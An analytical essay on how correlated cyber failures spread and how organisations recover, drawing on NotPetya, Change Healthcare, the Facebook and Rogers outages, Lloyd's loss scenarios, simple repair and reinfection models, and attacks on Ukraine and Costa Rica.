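Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, two or fewer fail on most days, and about six fail on the worst day in ten years. If they all rely on one supplier, which has the same 0.1% daily chance of failing and takes them all down with it, the average is still one company failure a day, but all 1,000 fail on the same day. The supplier has a 69% chance of getting through any one year without failing, so a few years without a failure are weak evidence that the arrangement is safe.

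Simultaneous failures also do more damage because repair capacity is limited. If ten crews can each restore one company a day, companies that fail independently are nearly always back within a day, but when 1,000 fail together, the last one waits 100 days and the average wait is about 50. The same number of failures then causes about 50 times as much lost service.

Real companies fall somewhere between these extremes. If *n* companies each fail with probability *p*, and any two companies' failures have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the daily number (the usual size of its swings around the average) is

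√( *np*(1 − *p*) · (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) )

In the example, this is 1.0 with no correlation and 31.6 with a correlation of 1. A correlation of only 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two companies, raises it to 3.3.

### What NotPetya's victims passed on

A company can also lose money because a supplier's computers failed, even if its own are fine. In *Pirates without Borders* (2020), Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva tried to measure these losses after NotPetya. They searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for victims outside Ukraine and Russia, and found eight listed companies with usable records, including Maersk, Merck and FedEx. They used a commercial database of almost a million trading relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight.

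They compared these companies with others of similar size in the same industry and country. In their example, two American makers of medical equipment differ mainly in that one ships with Maersk and the other with Evergreen. Only the first lost its shipping line in June 2017, so if its profits then fall behind the other's, NotPetya is the likely reason.

The customers' profits fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to their assets, about a quarter of the typical company's profitability. The victims' suppliers had no clear loss, and neither did the customers' own customers. Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight victims reported. (This is lost profit, although Halstead and Righetti call it revenue in their main text.)

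The evidence that customers lost money is fairly convincing, but the figure of four times is much less so. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in profits runs from about 0.1 to 2.5 points. The conversion to dollars also seems to be wrong. A fall of 1.3 points means $1.30 less profit for every $100 of assets. The affected customers had assets of about $9 trillion, according to the study's summary statistics, so the same fall at all of them would total about $118 billion. The published $7.3 billion instead matches 1.3% of their combined profits, which were about $560 billion a year. The economists call the $7.3 billion conservative, but it doesn't follow from their main result. The $118 billion isn't believable either, because the analysis gives small and giant companies equal weight, while the largest quarter of the customers held about four-fifths of the assets.

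Halstead and Righetti add that some of the victims' losses were only delays, such as €35 million of sales at the German company Beiersdorf that moved from one quarter to the next. Sales that the affected customers lost to competitors may be counted twice, because those competitors can be in the comparison group. However, a rough allowance for Ukraine, adjusted for its lower incomes, raised their estimate of NotPetya's total cost to about $17 billion.

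The affected customers got through the disruption by spending their cash and drawing on bank credit, and Crosignani and colleagues found no cuts in employment or investment. They note that this happened during an economic expansion, when banks were willing to lend.

### One clearinghouse for much of American medicine

In February 2024, an attack on one company, Change Healthcare, left hospitals and doctors across the United States unable to collect their pay. Change Healthcare, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group, runs a claims clearinghouse. The clearinghouse checks patients' insurance when they arrive, then sends the doctor's bill, or claim, to the insurer and can pass the payment back.

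Estimates of Change's share depend on what is counted. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* says the company touched one in three patient records. Government Technology cites a House committee's figure of nearly 40% of claims, while the Star Tribune's *Justice Department sues to block UnitedHealth Group acquisition of Change Healthcare* reports that United itself had put the share at about half. The Office of Financial Research (2024), part of the US Treasury, gives 44% of the money flowing through the medical system. *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), by UnitedHealth's chief executive, puts Change's share of payment delivery much lower, at about 6%.

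On 12 February, criminals used stolen login details to enter Change's systems through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. Nine days later they encrypted the systems, and UnitedHealth immediately cut the connections to Change's data centres. Witty told senators that this kept the ransomware from reaching anyone else, but it also halted claims processing. The attack reached Change's backups too, because Change had not properly isolated them. Witty decided to pay a ransom, but engineers still rebuilt the data centre network from the ground up and replaced thousands of laptops.

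| Service | Stage of recovery | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy claims | 99% of pharmacies able to process claims | 15 days |
| Payments | Platform restored | about 30 days |
| Payments | 86% of earlier volume | 70 days |
| Medical claims | Largest clearinghouses due back online | about 32 days |
| Medical claims | Clearinghouse services declared restored | about 9 months |

The first stages of the recovery went roughly to plan, but the rest took far longer. On 7 March, UnitedHealth Group (2024) promised to start reconnecting the claims network on 18 March and restore service through that week, and Cybersecurity Dive (2024) reported that the largest clearinghouses were due back the following weekend. The company did not announce that it had restored its clearinghouse services until November (Becker's Hospital Review, *Change Healthcare restores claims clearinghouse*).

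By 1 May, though, claims across the health system were flowing at near-normal levels, according to Witty, partly because hospitals and doctors had switched to other routes. UnitedHealth itself had directed work to Change's competitors. Productivity recovered months before availability because the country had other clearinghouses.

Switching away from Change was hard. According to the Office of Financial Research, more than a third of Change's clients had signed contracts that made it their only clearinghouse, and some insurers accepted claims only through Change. Even a hospital that used a rival clearinghouse couldn't bill those insurers. Change waived the exclusivity terms after the attack, but moving to a new clearinghouse was still slow and expensive.

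### Loans to replace the missing money

Failures can also spread through unpaid bills, as Gofman (2020) notes in a discussion of the NotPetya study. Hospitals' revenue in the first quarter of 2024 fell about 17% short of projections. In the American Hospital Association's March survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported some financial effect and a third said the attack on Change Healthcare had disrupted more than half of their revenue. Three in five expected to need between two weeks and three months to return to normal after Change was fully restored. The association had a reason to emphasise the damage because it was pressing for help at the time, but backlogs after other outages make such a delay plausible.

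UnitedHealth and Medicare lent providers part of the missing money. UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion by late April. Its total eventually reached $8.5 billion, according to Becker's. The April sum went to about a third of the tax identification numbers used by Change's providers, according to Medical Economics. Medicare advanced $2.55 billion to hospitals and similar providers and $717 million to doctors and suppliers, according to CMS (2024), the agency that runs Medicare.

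The Office of Financial Research compares $9.7 billion of this aid with the $375 billion in claims that Change normally handled each quarter, and judges that 2.6% was probably inadequate. This comparison understates how much of the shortfall the aid covered, because most of the $375 billion was never missing. If the whole sector had the same 17% shortfall as the hospitals, the gap was about $64 billion, and the $9.7 billion covered about 15% of it.

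Large hospitals typically have enough cash to last four to ten months. Small practices don't, and the Office of Financial Research cites an American Medical Association finding that 55% of doctors used their own money to cover expenses. A few providers closed or sold their businesses. Two months after the attack, UnitedHealth was telling shareholders that business was largely back to normal, but a therapist in Minnesota told KFF Health News that "we are still desperately struggling" (*Medical Providers Still Grappling With UnitedHealth Cyberattack*).

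Many hospitals received their money late but did not lose it. Medicare had recovered over 96% of its advances by mid-June. Among 476 hospitals that received these advances, Medicare revenue dropped sharply until the end of March, then rose above the previous year's level in April and May, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency*. Borrowers repaid UnitedHealth's loans more slowly, returning $3.2 billion by November.

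The Medicare money also went to the wrong places. The agency based each payment on 30 days of a hospital's usual income, whatever the hospital had lost. HealthLeaders reports that the median recipient got $314,302 more than its shortfall. Hundreds of rural and independent hospitals got nothing, according to *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* (McDill, 2025). The loans probably prevented bankruptcies, as the Office of Financial Research believes, although nobody can say how many. They were possible because Medicare and the rest of UnitedHealth had money and a working way to send it. An attack that disabled payment systems more widely could have left both lenders unable to pay.

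### The limit on repair labour

Spending more money does little to speed up recovery if every organisation needs the same technicians. Suppose that each of the 8.5 million computers in the CrowdStrike failure needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, or about 2.1 million hours in total. If 50,000 technicians each worked ten hours a day, they would finish in a little over four days. In general, *N* machines that need *m* hours each take *Nm*/(*Wh*) days to fix when *W* technicians work *h* hours a day. Ten times as many machines would take the same technicians about six weeks.

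The 15 minutes and the 50,000 technicians are illustrative, but the recovery time they give is of the right order of magnitude, since 97% of sensors were online six days after the actual failure. Recovery would take longer if data were destroyed. If reinstalling each computer took a technician two hours, the same technicians would need 34 days for the 8.5 million machines and most of a year for 85 million.

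The formula is too pessimistic if the number of people doing repairs grows with the number of broken machines. Many people, for example, can repair their own laptops if somebody sends them clear instructions. Halstead and Righetti add that cleaning 100 million machines may not cost a hundred times as much as cleaning one million, because technicians can reuse their methods, though somebody may still have to walk to each machine. The formula is too optimistic if the technicians' own computers are down, or if a company counts on borrowing staff, as Maersk did, but the organisations that could lend them are down too.

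The order of repair matters as much as the total repair time. In the six-week case, technicians who started with the most important tenth of the machines would finish those in about four days. But nobody sets repair priorities across a whole economy, and a bank can outbid a hospital for technicians.

The labour limit doesn't apply when engineers can fix a shared system remotely, as Google's engineers did in June 2025. Switching off the faulty code would not have taken them longer if Google had had twice as many customers.

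### When the repair needs the system that failed

Circular dependence means that people need a system in order to repair it. In several of the 2025 cloud outages, customers lost the tools they needed to respond, but the provider's engineers had another way to access the system. Facebook's engineers lacked one when their network failed on 4 October 2021.

During routine maintenance, Facebook engineers ran a command to check the capacity of the network that joins the company's data centres. A tool that should have blocked the command had a bug, and the command disconnected all the data centres. Other computers rely on a set of Facebook's servers to find its websites. As designed, these servers withdrew from the internet when they lost contact with the data centres, so users could not reach Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp.

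The engineers' repair tools relied on the same address servers, and their separate emergency network was down too. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, said afterwards that engineers had to travel to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them. They then restored traffic gradually, because a sudden jump in electricity use could have caused new failures. The outage lasted about six hours.

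The Canadian telecoms company Rogers had a longer version of this problem on 8 July 2022, when an error during an upgrade took down its mobile and internet networks. More than 12 million customers lost service, many for about a day. A review by the consultancy Xona Partners for Canada's telecoms regulator found that engineers relied on the failed network to access the equipment. Staff carried Rogers phones, so they struggled to reach each other until the company sent out competitors' SIM cards. Finding the cause took them 14 hours. Debit card payments also failed across the country because the payment network Interac relied on Rogers.

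Larger loops of dependence exist between industries. Grid operators need communications to coordinate a restart after a blackout, and phone masts need the grid once their batteries run out. Breaking such a loop requires something that does not depend on it, such as a power station that can start without outside electricity, a radio, or a competitor's SIM card. Correlated failures are dangerous partly because they can disable these too. The competitors' SIM cards that Rogers sent out during its outage would not have worked if Canada's other mobile networks had failed on the same day.

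### What insurers assume

Because very large correlated failures are rare, insurers use invented scenarios to estimate their cost. In 2019 the insurance market Lloyd's published one called Bashe, which Halstead and Righetti examine. In the scenario, an employee opens a malicious email attachment, and a worm encrypts computers on the company's network and emails itself to everyone in the address books it finds.

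| | Mildest version | Most severe version |
|---|---|---|
| Devices with a vulnerable operating system | 43% | 97% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 613,000 |
| Computers infected in the median company | about 15% | about 15% |
| Direct losses | $59 billion | $133 billion |
| Losses passed on to others | $26 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $193 billion |

In the most severe version, the worm also deletes backups. The totals seem to depend far more on the multiplier for losses passed on than on whether the version is mild or severe. Lloyd's adds about 45 cents for each dollar of direct loss, whereas Crosignani and colleagues added four dollars. With their multiplier, the mildest version would cost $295 billion. A lower multiplier makes sense for a wide attack, because many of a victim's customers would also be victims, and their losses would already count as direct.

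Other assumptions by Lloyd's may be too mild. NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank, and WannaCry reportedly reached the same share at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, both far above the 15% that Lloyd's assumes. A higher infection rate may add less damage than expected, though, because a company may have to stop work once a tenth of its computers are infected. Lloyd's also sets the clean-up cost at $350 per device, apparently without raising it to account for a shortage of technicians.

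In a later scenario, from October 2023, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack on a major financial payments system and estimated a much larger loss, of $3.5 trillion to the world economy over five years. This is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The loss is the gap between projected economic output with and without the attack, so it includes years of slower growth after the payments system is working again. The $3.5 trillion is under 1% of what the world produces in five years.

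The payments scenario's $3.5 trillion total is about 18 times the most severe Bashe total, mainly because Lloyd's measured something broader. Bashe adds up interrupted business and repairs at infected companies and their trading partners. The payments scenario follows the whole economy for five years after the loss of something that nearly every business uses. Neither is a forecast, and no attack has come close to either total. They are most useful for showing which assumptions matter, above all how easily people could find another way to pay.

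### What has contained failures

Alternative suppliers made a large difference to the customers of companies hit by NotPetya. Crosignani and colleagues found that customers with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry lost 2.9 percentage points of profitability, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. The estimate for the second group is imprecise enough to allow a loss of more than one percentage point, but the gap is in the expected direction. Within six months, affected customers had added 13–15% more new suppliers in the victim's industry than similar companies had.

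Keeping systems separate within a company also limits damage. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million to the NotPetya attack of June 2017, a twelfth of what the food company Mondelez lost. Crosignani and colleagues attribute this to WPP never having fully integrated its systems. Change Healthcare's systems were also separate enough from the rest of UnitedHealth's that engineers could cut them off on the first day.

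Variety in software limits how far one attack can spread. WannaCry worked only on older versions of Windows, which ran on about a fifth of the world's computers, and Microsoft knew of no infected Windows 10 user. Variety protects the world better than it protects a single company, because IT departments tend to give everyone the same system. Telefónica could therefore lose 90% of its machines to a worm that would not have infected most of the world's computers.

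Separating systems by region contains some failures but not all. In June 2025, a faulty policy at Google reached every region within seconds because the regions shared a database, even though their machines were separate. Amazon's failure in October 2025 stayed largely within its Virginia region.

A backup supplier also needs spare capacity. If a clearinghouse with 40% of the market fails, its rivals have to handle two-thirds more claims than usual to replace it. The AAFP's *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* advises family doctors to set up a second clearinghouse in advance and to keep the ability to submit claims on paper. A second clearinghouse costs money every year and is useful only when the first one fails, so many small practices will probably go without. Interac had a stronger incentive, and after the Rogers outage it said it would add another network supplier.

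## Does recovery still work when the attacker stays and adapts?

Human attackers have sometimes tried to stop their victims from recovering, and so far they have mostly failed. Ukraine's power companies restored electricity within hours in 2015 and 2016. The country's largest mobile operator restored all its services in eight days in 2023, although the attackers kept trying to strike again. Costa Rica did worse in 2022, when its tax and customs systems were down for almost two months and a second attack hit its health service before the country had recovered from the first. These outcomes matter a great deal because an attacker doesn't have to return very often to do lasting damage.

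### How often would an attacker have to return?

Suppose an attacker disables each working system at an average rate λ, and technicians repair each broken one at an average rate μ. After a while, the number of systems that break each day equals the number that come back. If *d* is the share that is down, then λ(1 − *d*) = μ*d*, which gives

*d* = λ/(λ + μ)

If repairs take ten days on average, μ is 1/10 per day. An attacker that strikes once and leaves puts each system out of service for ten days. If it strikes each system again an average of 30 days after the repair, λ is 1/30 per day and *d* is 25%, so a quarter of the systems are down at any moment during the campaign. Over a year, each system loses about 91 days instead of ten.

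| Average repair time | Down if the next hit comes after 3 days | After 30 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 25% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10 days | 77% | 25% | 3% |
| 30 days | 91% | 50% | 8% |

Repairing twice as fast helps as much as halving the frequency of attacks, because *d* depends only on the ratio of the attack rate to the repair rate.

In the first week, it would be hard to tell an outage with repeated attacks from a one-off failure. Suppose every system is down at the start and repair times vary randomly around ten days. After five days, 39% of systems would be back if the attacker had left, and 36% if it was striking again every 30 days. After 30 days the difference would be clear, with 95% of systems back in the first case and 74% in the second.

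The formula is too optimistic if broken systems have to wait for a technician. Suppose a company has 1,000 systems and can complete 20 repairs a day. An attacker that hits each working system every 30 days would break about 33 a day at first, so the number of working systems would fall until the attacker was breaking only 20 a day. At that point 600 systems would be working and 40% would be down, however quick each repair is once a technician starts it.

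The formula also assumes that λ stays the same. A skilled attacker might learn and strike more often, while a victim that closes the attacker's way in would bring λ down towards zero. Past campaigns are useful mainly as evidence of whether λ rises or falls.

### When infected machines reinfect repaired ones

With a worm, λ depends on how many machines are already infected. *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology* describes two standard epidemiological models for this. A machine that recovers can be reinfected in the first model but is immune in the second.

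A worm can reinfect machines that technicians have already cleaned. Suppose each infected machine infects others at a rate β while nearly all the others are healthy, and technicians clean each infected machine at a rate μ. If β is greater than μ, the outbreak never ends, and the infected share settles at 1 − μ/β. For example, if an infected machine initially infects another every five days and cleaning takes ten days, half of all machines are infected in the long run. If technicians cut the cleaning time to four days, the worm dies out. Fast enough repairs can therefore eliminate a worm, whereas an outside attacker who keeps striking always leaves some systems down.

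If technicians also install a patch that makes each cleaned machine immune, the worm eventually dies out because too few machines are left to infect. But if each infected machine infected another every five days and took ten days to clean, about 80% of machines would catch the worm before it died out.

Both models assume that any machine can infect any other equally easily. In a real network, a few machines have far more connections than the rest, which makes a worm much harder to eliminate. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied very uneven networks in which recovered machines can be infected again. They found no threshold, so in theory even a slow-spreading worm persists.

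The threshold is approximately the average number of connections per machine divided by the average of the squared number of connections. In a hypothetical network where 99% of machines have four connections and 1% have 400, the threshold is about 0.005. If every machine had the same average of about eight connections, it would be about 0.125. Technicians would therefore have to clean machines about 25 times as fast in the uneven network to stop the same worm. But they would do best to start with the best-connected 1%, because making those machines immune would raise the threshold more than fifty-fold.

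Immunity helps even when a network is only moderately uneven. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) reports that such networks have no threshold if machines can be reinfected, but keep one if recovery gives immunity. Strictly, these results apply only to very large networks. A worm can also persist without being common, and *Networking* (2011) describes computer viruses on the internet as "persistent but limited", despite antivirus software.

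The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw a month earlier, but the worm could also spread through weak passwords and USB sticks, so a cleaned computer could be reinfected. A coalition of companies and researchers blocked most of the web addresses that its makers could have used to send it instructions. Even so, researchers at Delft University of Technology counted about a million infected machines six years later. Most of these computers went on working because Conficker's makers never used it to destroy anything. Its survival shows that cleaning every machine is very hard, but also that an infection can persist without causing an outage.

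### Why chosen targets do more harm than random ones

An attacker, unlike an accident, can pick the systems that others depend on most. Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), measured the difference this makes on a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, each a network such as an internet provider's. They removed nodes and calculated the average number of steps between those that remained.

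Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random made no difference. Removing the best-connected 2.5%, about 155 nodes, more than tripled the average distance between nodes, and removing about 3% this way broke the map into separate pieces. An artificial network with a few very well-connected nodes showed the same pattern, but in one where all nodes had similar numbers of connections, it hardly mattered which nodes were removed.

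The calculation doesn't show that an attacker could break up the internet by disabling fewer than 200 networks, because it leaves out repairs and treats every connection as equal, whatever traffic it carries. John Doyle and colleagues argued in 2005 that the internet's best-connected routers tend to sit near its edges, where they serve many customers, so losing them would cut off those customers without breaking up the core.

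Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, also caution against judging importance by counting connections. They model the whole system instead, as a contest in which each side responds to the other:

min over *w* ∈ *W* of max over *x* ∈ *X*(*w*) of min over *y* ∈ *Y*(*x*) of *cy*

The defender first chooses what to protect (*w*) within a budget. The attacker sees that choice and picks the targets (*x*) that will cost the defender most. The operator then runs whatever is left (*y*) as cheaply as possible. The cost of each activity is *c*, which includes penalties for customers without service.

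In one example, an attacker can cut four of the 69 power lines in a test grid, and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand costs $1,000. With no lines protected, the worst attack costs $915,023 an hour. The best plan for protecting eight lines reduces that to $421,028, and it protects only two of the four lines cut in the worst attack. The attacker leaves the other two alone because cutting four entirely different lines now does more harm. If the defender instead protects all four and chooses the remaining four as well as possible, the attacker switches to different lines and the cost is $538,192 an hour.

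Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the system perfectly, so their results are a worst case. Their model also shows that protecting a few parts can make an attack much harder. In the model of a section of the US oil reserve in Louisiana, destroying two sites would stop all output. If those sites' links to the rest of the network were protected, an attacker would have to destroy at least seven other components to cut output below half.

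### Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of three regional power companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of each other, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a report by the American cybersecurity agency CISA.

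The attackers also tried to slow the repairs. They wiped computers, corrupted the devices that connected substations to the control network, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. At one company they flooded the call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages. CISA's investigators concluded that most of these steps were meant to interfere with restoration, which makes this one of the clearest cases of attackers targeting recovery.

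After the cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, staff fully restored power within about six hours by driving out to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Robert M. Lee, who heads the security firm Dragos, and Tim Conway of the SANS Institute both investigated the attack. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, they say people often misread this recovery as a defensive success. They credit its speed mainly to operators who still knew how to run the grid manually, and add that the companies lost their automation for almost a year. The companies' own computers therefore took about 1,500 times as long to recover as the electricity supply.

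The attackers returned in December 2016 with malware called Crashoverride and cut power from a transmission substation near Kyiv. Lee and Conway say the malware did in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes in 2015. Recovery was also faster than in 2015. The grid operator's head said staff switched to manual control, began restoring power after 30 minutes and finished in just over an hour (Security Affairs, *A new Ukraine power outage may have been caused by hackers*).

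Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, attacked Ukraine's power system twice in 2022. Ukraine's computer emergency team and its partners stopped the first attack, on an energy provider in April, according to Help Net Security's *Sandworm hackers incapacitated Ukrainian power grid amid missile strike*. By June Sandworm was inside another organisation's network, and on 10 October it probably tripped a substation's circuit breakers, according to *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023). Two days later it released data-wiping malware on the same organisation's office computers.

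That second strike did little to prolong the outage, although it looks like the repeated attack in the repair model. The wiper missed the machine that controlled the substation, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT Sandworm Disrupted Power in Ukraine Using Novel OT Techniques* describes the wiper's purpose as limiting the investigation. The power cut lasted less than a day, according to SC Media.

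### A mobile network with 24 million users

On 12 December 2023, attackers wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cutting off 24 million subscribers. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, said the attackers had been inside the company's systems since at least May and probably had full access by November (The Moscow Times, *Ukraine Says Russian Hackers Breached Telecom Giant Months Ahead of Cyberattack*, 2024).

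Voice calls began to return the next evening, although Kyivstar's parent company, VEON, warned of possible setbacks (*Kyivstar starts restoring voice services on its network following widespread cyber-attack*, 2023). VEON reported that more than 90% of base stations in government-held territory were working after two days and 99% after seven, when every type of service was available again. Kyivstar's chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, declared the recovery complete on 20 December.

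Vitiuk said in a statement from the security service, the SSU, that the attackers meant to prolong the outage with a series of strikes, and that his agency had stopped several further attempts. He thought a longer outage could have spread to rival operators, because customers were moving to them and their networks might not have coped with the extra load for long.

In The Record's *CEO of Ukraine's largest telecom operator describes Russian cyberattack*, Komarov said that after wiping the virtual servers, the attackers tried to damage physical equipment, including nearly 100,000 base stations. Technicians would have had to repair these by hand, which he thought would take months. He said this second part of the plan failed because Kyivstar disconnected equipment quickly, the first wave of the attack got in the way of the second, and the attackers had not allowed for the variety of manufacturers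 that made the company's equipment.

The recovery dates are not in doubt, and the two men's claim that the attackers planned more than one strike is plausible, though both had reasons to tell the story this way. The security service wanted credit for the defence, and Komarov, who called the attack "a meticulously planned military operation", had to explain how intruders had stayed in his network for seven months. According to The Record, the repairs cost Kyivstar much less than the fees it waived for customers.

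### Costa Rica, attacked twice

The criminal group Conti, whose ransomware had hit Ireland's health service a year earlier, broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry on 17 April 2022. It demanded $10 million and claimed that it had encrypted the ministry's backups and had secret access to many other ministries. The government refused to pay. Over the next few days, Conti attacked other public bodies, including the meteorological institute and the labour ministry. On 22 April the government reported no new attacks since the day before, but the next day Conti hit a public electricity company in Cartago.

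The ministry's tax and customs systems took almost two months to restart, according to Asero, a consultancy. On 31 May, while that work was still going on, a second group, Hive, attacked the national health service, which switched off all its critical systems, including the country's digital patient records. The attack damaged about 85% of the health service's servers. Q Costa Rica reports that hospitals and clinics had rescheduled 34,677 appointments, or 7% of the total, by 6 June.

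Ransomware experts told Krebs on Security (2022) that they had good reason to think the same criminals were behind both attacks, and that Hive was helping Conti rebrand to get around sanctions. Hive denied any connection. If the experts were right, the attackers returned in six weeks with a new name and a new target. The health service had also been warned by an attack on its personnel website in April.

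The attackers did not need much skill. *Ransomware en Costa Rica* (Carrillo-Espinoza, 2026) examines attacks on the health service, the transport ministry and the state oil refiner between 2019 and 2024. Where technical details were public, the attackers had got in through remote-access services exposed to the internet or through deceptive emails. None of the three bodies had isolated backups, so the attackers encrypted the recovery systems too, which prolonged the outages. Carrillo-Espinoza, a security consultant, blames years of neglected maintenance more than the attackers' abilities.

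Estimates of the cost are rough. Asero reports that a trade association put losses at $125 million in the first two days, whereas Carrillo-Espinoza puts the cost of Conti's whole campaign at $125 million or more.

| Attack | Recovery of service | What took longer | Did the attacker return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Power: about 6 hours | Automation: almost a year | After a year, at another company |
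| Ukraine's grid, 2016 | Power: just over an hour | – | In 2022 |
| Ukraine's grid, October 2022 | Power: less than a day | – | After 2 days, with a wiper |
| Kyivstar, 2023 | Over 90% of base stations: 2 days | All services: 8 days | Tried to, without success |
| Costa Rica, 2022 | Tax and customs: almost 2 months | – | Other agencies within days. Health service after 6 weeks, probably the same people |

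### Attacks on backups and repeat victims

Ransomware groups attack backups because a victim that can restore its data has less reason to pay. In early 2024 the security company Sophos published a survey of 2,974 organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year. Of these, 94% said the attackers had tried to damage their backups, and 57% of the attempts succeeded. Of the organisations whose backups survived, 46% recovered fully within a week, compared with 26% of those whose backups did not.

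Sophos sells protection against such attacks, and its figures depend on what IT managers remembered and were willing to report. The gap in recovery times may also exaggerate the effect of backups, because organisations that protect their backups well are probably better run in other ways too. But Change Healthcare and Costa Rica make the direction of the result hard to doubt. In the repair model, an attacker that destroys backups lowers μ, which raises the share of systems down even if attacks are no more frequent.

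Good evidence on how often attackers return is scarcer. In September 2023 the FBI warned of criminals who hit the same victim with two kinds of ransomware within ten days, usually within 48 hours. It did not say what share of victims this happened to. The security company Cybereason reported in 2024 that 78% of the organisations in its survey that had paid a ransom were attacked again. That figure is a poor guide to the risk for victims in general, because criminals have a particular reason to return to someone who pays. Cybereason also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a high figure.

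Sophos investigated a case in which three ransomware groups hit the same car-parts supplier in May 2022. The first two attacked within two hours of each other, the third attacked two weeks later, and all three used the same opening in the company's firewall. λ stays high until someone closes such an opening, however well the technicians repair the damage.

### Getting the attacker out

Eviction means removing all of an attacker's access to a network, including every account it holds and every hidden entry point. It is harder than repairing machines because defenders can't see what they have missed. If they reset most of the stolen passwords but overlook one, the attacker can use it to steal the new ones.

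American telecoms companies ran into this problem with Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. US officials confirmed in late 2024 that the group was inside several of the country's largest networks. That December, CISA's Jeff Greene said it was impossible to predict when the companies would fully evict it. AT&T and Verizon announced at the end of the month that they had dealt with the intrusion. Cisco Talos later reported that the group had kept its access to one network for more than three years. The hackers used valid passwords and ordinary router settings, so their activity was hard to tell apart from an engineer's work.

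Salt Typhoon was spying, so phones kept working and there was no outage to recover from. If the group had wanted to cut off calls, engineers would have had to either repair the networks while the attackers watched and could undo their work, or disconnect large parts of the networks to search for hidden access.

Thorough checks slow recovery but can still be worthwhile. In the repair model, ten-day repairs with a new hit every 30 days leave 25% of systems down. If technicians spend five more days on each system looking for hidden access, and the attacker then needs a year to get back in, the share falls to 4%. Jaguar Land Rover and the Irish health service made roughly this choice when they kept systems offline until investigators had checked them. However, the checks may take weeks and still miss something.

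### Why attackers run out of ways in

Every attack reveals that somebody is inside the network and shows investigators how they got in, and a wiper may destroy the machines the attacker was using. The teams that attacked Ukraine spent months preparing for each strike. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2016), co-written by Lee and Conway, finds that the 2015 attackers could have been in the networks for six months or more. They used that access to cause a power cut of about six hours, then needed another year to cause one elsewhere. An attacker that could prepare in days would be far more dangerous, even if each strike did no more damage.

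If attackers use up their ways in faster than they find new ones, λ falls and the total damage has a limit. Suppose an attacker hits each system once every 30 days at first, but this rate halves every 60 days as victims learn. Each system would then suffer fewer than three further hits on average, however long the campaign lasted. If each repair took ten days, those hits would put the system out of service for less than a month in total, compared with about three months every year if the rate never fell.

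Victims can also disconnect their networks. This stops a remote attacker at once, but it stops the service too, so an attacker that wanted an outage may get one if the victim discovers it and disconnects. Disconnecting works best where people can carry on without the network. Ukraine's engineers could close a breaker by hand, and Maersk's ships could sail after NotPetya, but nobody can route millions of phone calls by hand. Manual operation also needs staff who have practised it. CISA advises companies to prepare for a control system that is actively working against them, which is much harder than preparing for one that has stopped.

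Defenders can surprise attackers as well. Brown and colleagues modelled patrols on a stretch of the US–Mexico border near Yuma, Arizona. With two checkpoints, road patrols, sensors and a helicopter, all visible, the chance of catching someone who crossed was 11%. One hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60%, though Brown and colleagues add that infiltrators would eventually catch on. Fake accounts and decoy servers work similarly on a computer network, where an intruder who touches one reveals its presence.

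Finally, criminals depend on their own computers, which police can seize. In July 2022, two months after the attack on Costa Rica's health service, FBI agents got inside Hive's network. They secretly passed decryption keys to victims for months, and in January 2023 American and European authorities seized the group's servers. This ended Hive, although its members could join other groups, as Conti's had done.

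### Resilience or restraint in Ukraine?

Russia's hackers have caused three power cuts in Ukraine, none longer than a day. This could mean that Ukraine's grid is hard to keep offline, or that Russia never tried very hard to do so.

The early attacks give some support to the idea that the attackers held back. In 2015 they controlled breakers at three companies but affected so few of Ukraine's electricity users that E-ISAC and SANS rated the impact on the grid as a whole as low. Lee and Conway say that Crashoverride could handle several types of grid equipment it did not need for the 2016 attack, so the attack may have been partly a trial run. After 2022, Russia could destroy power stations with missiles, and closing a breaker cannot reverse that damage, so the hackers' work may have become less important. Vitiuk suggested that the attackers struck Kyivstar on the day they did because a colonel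 wanted to be promoted to general.

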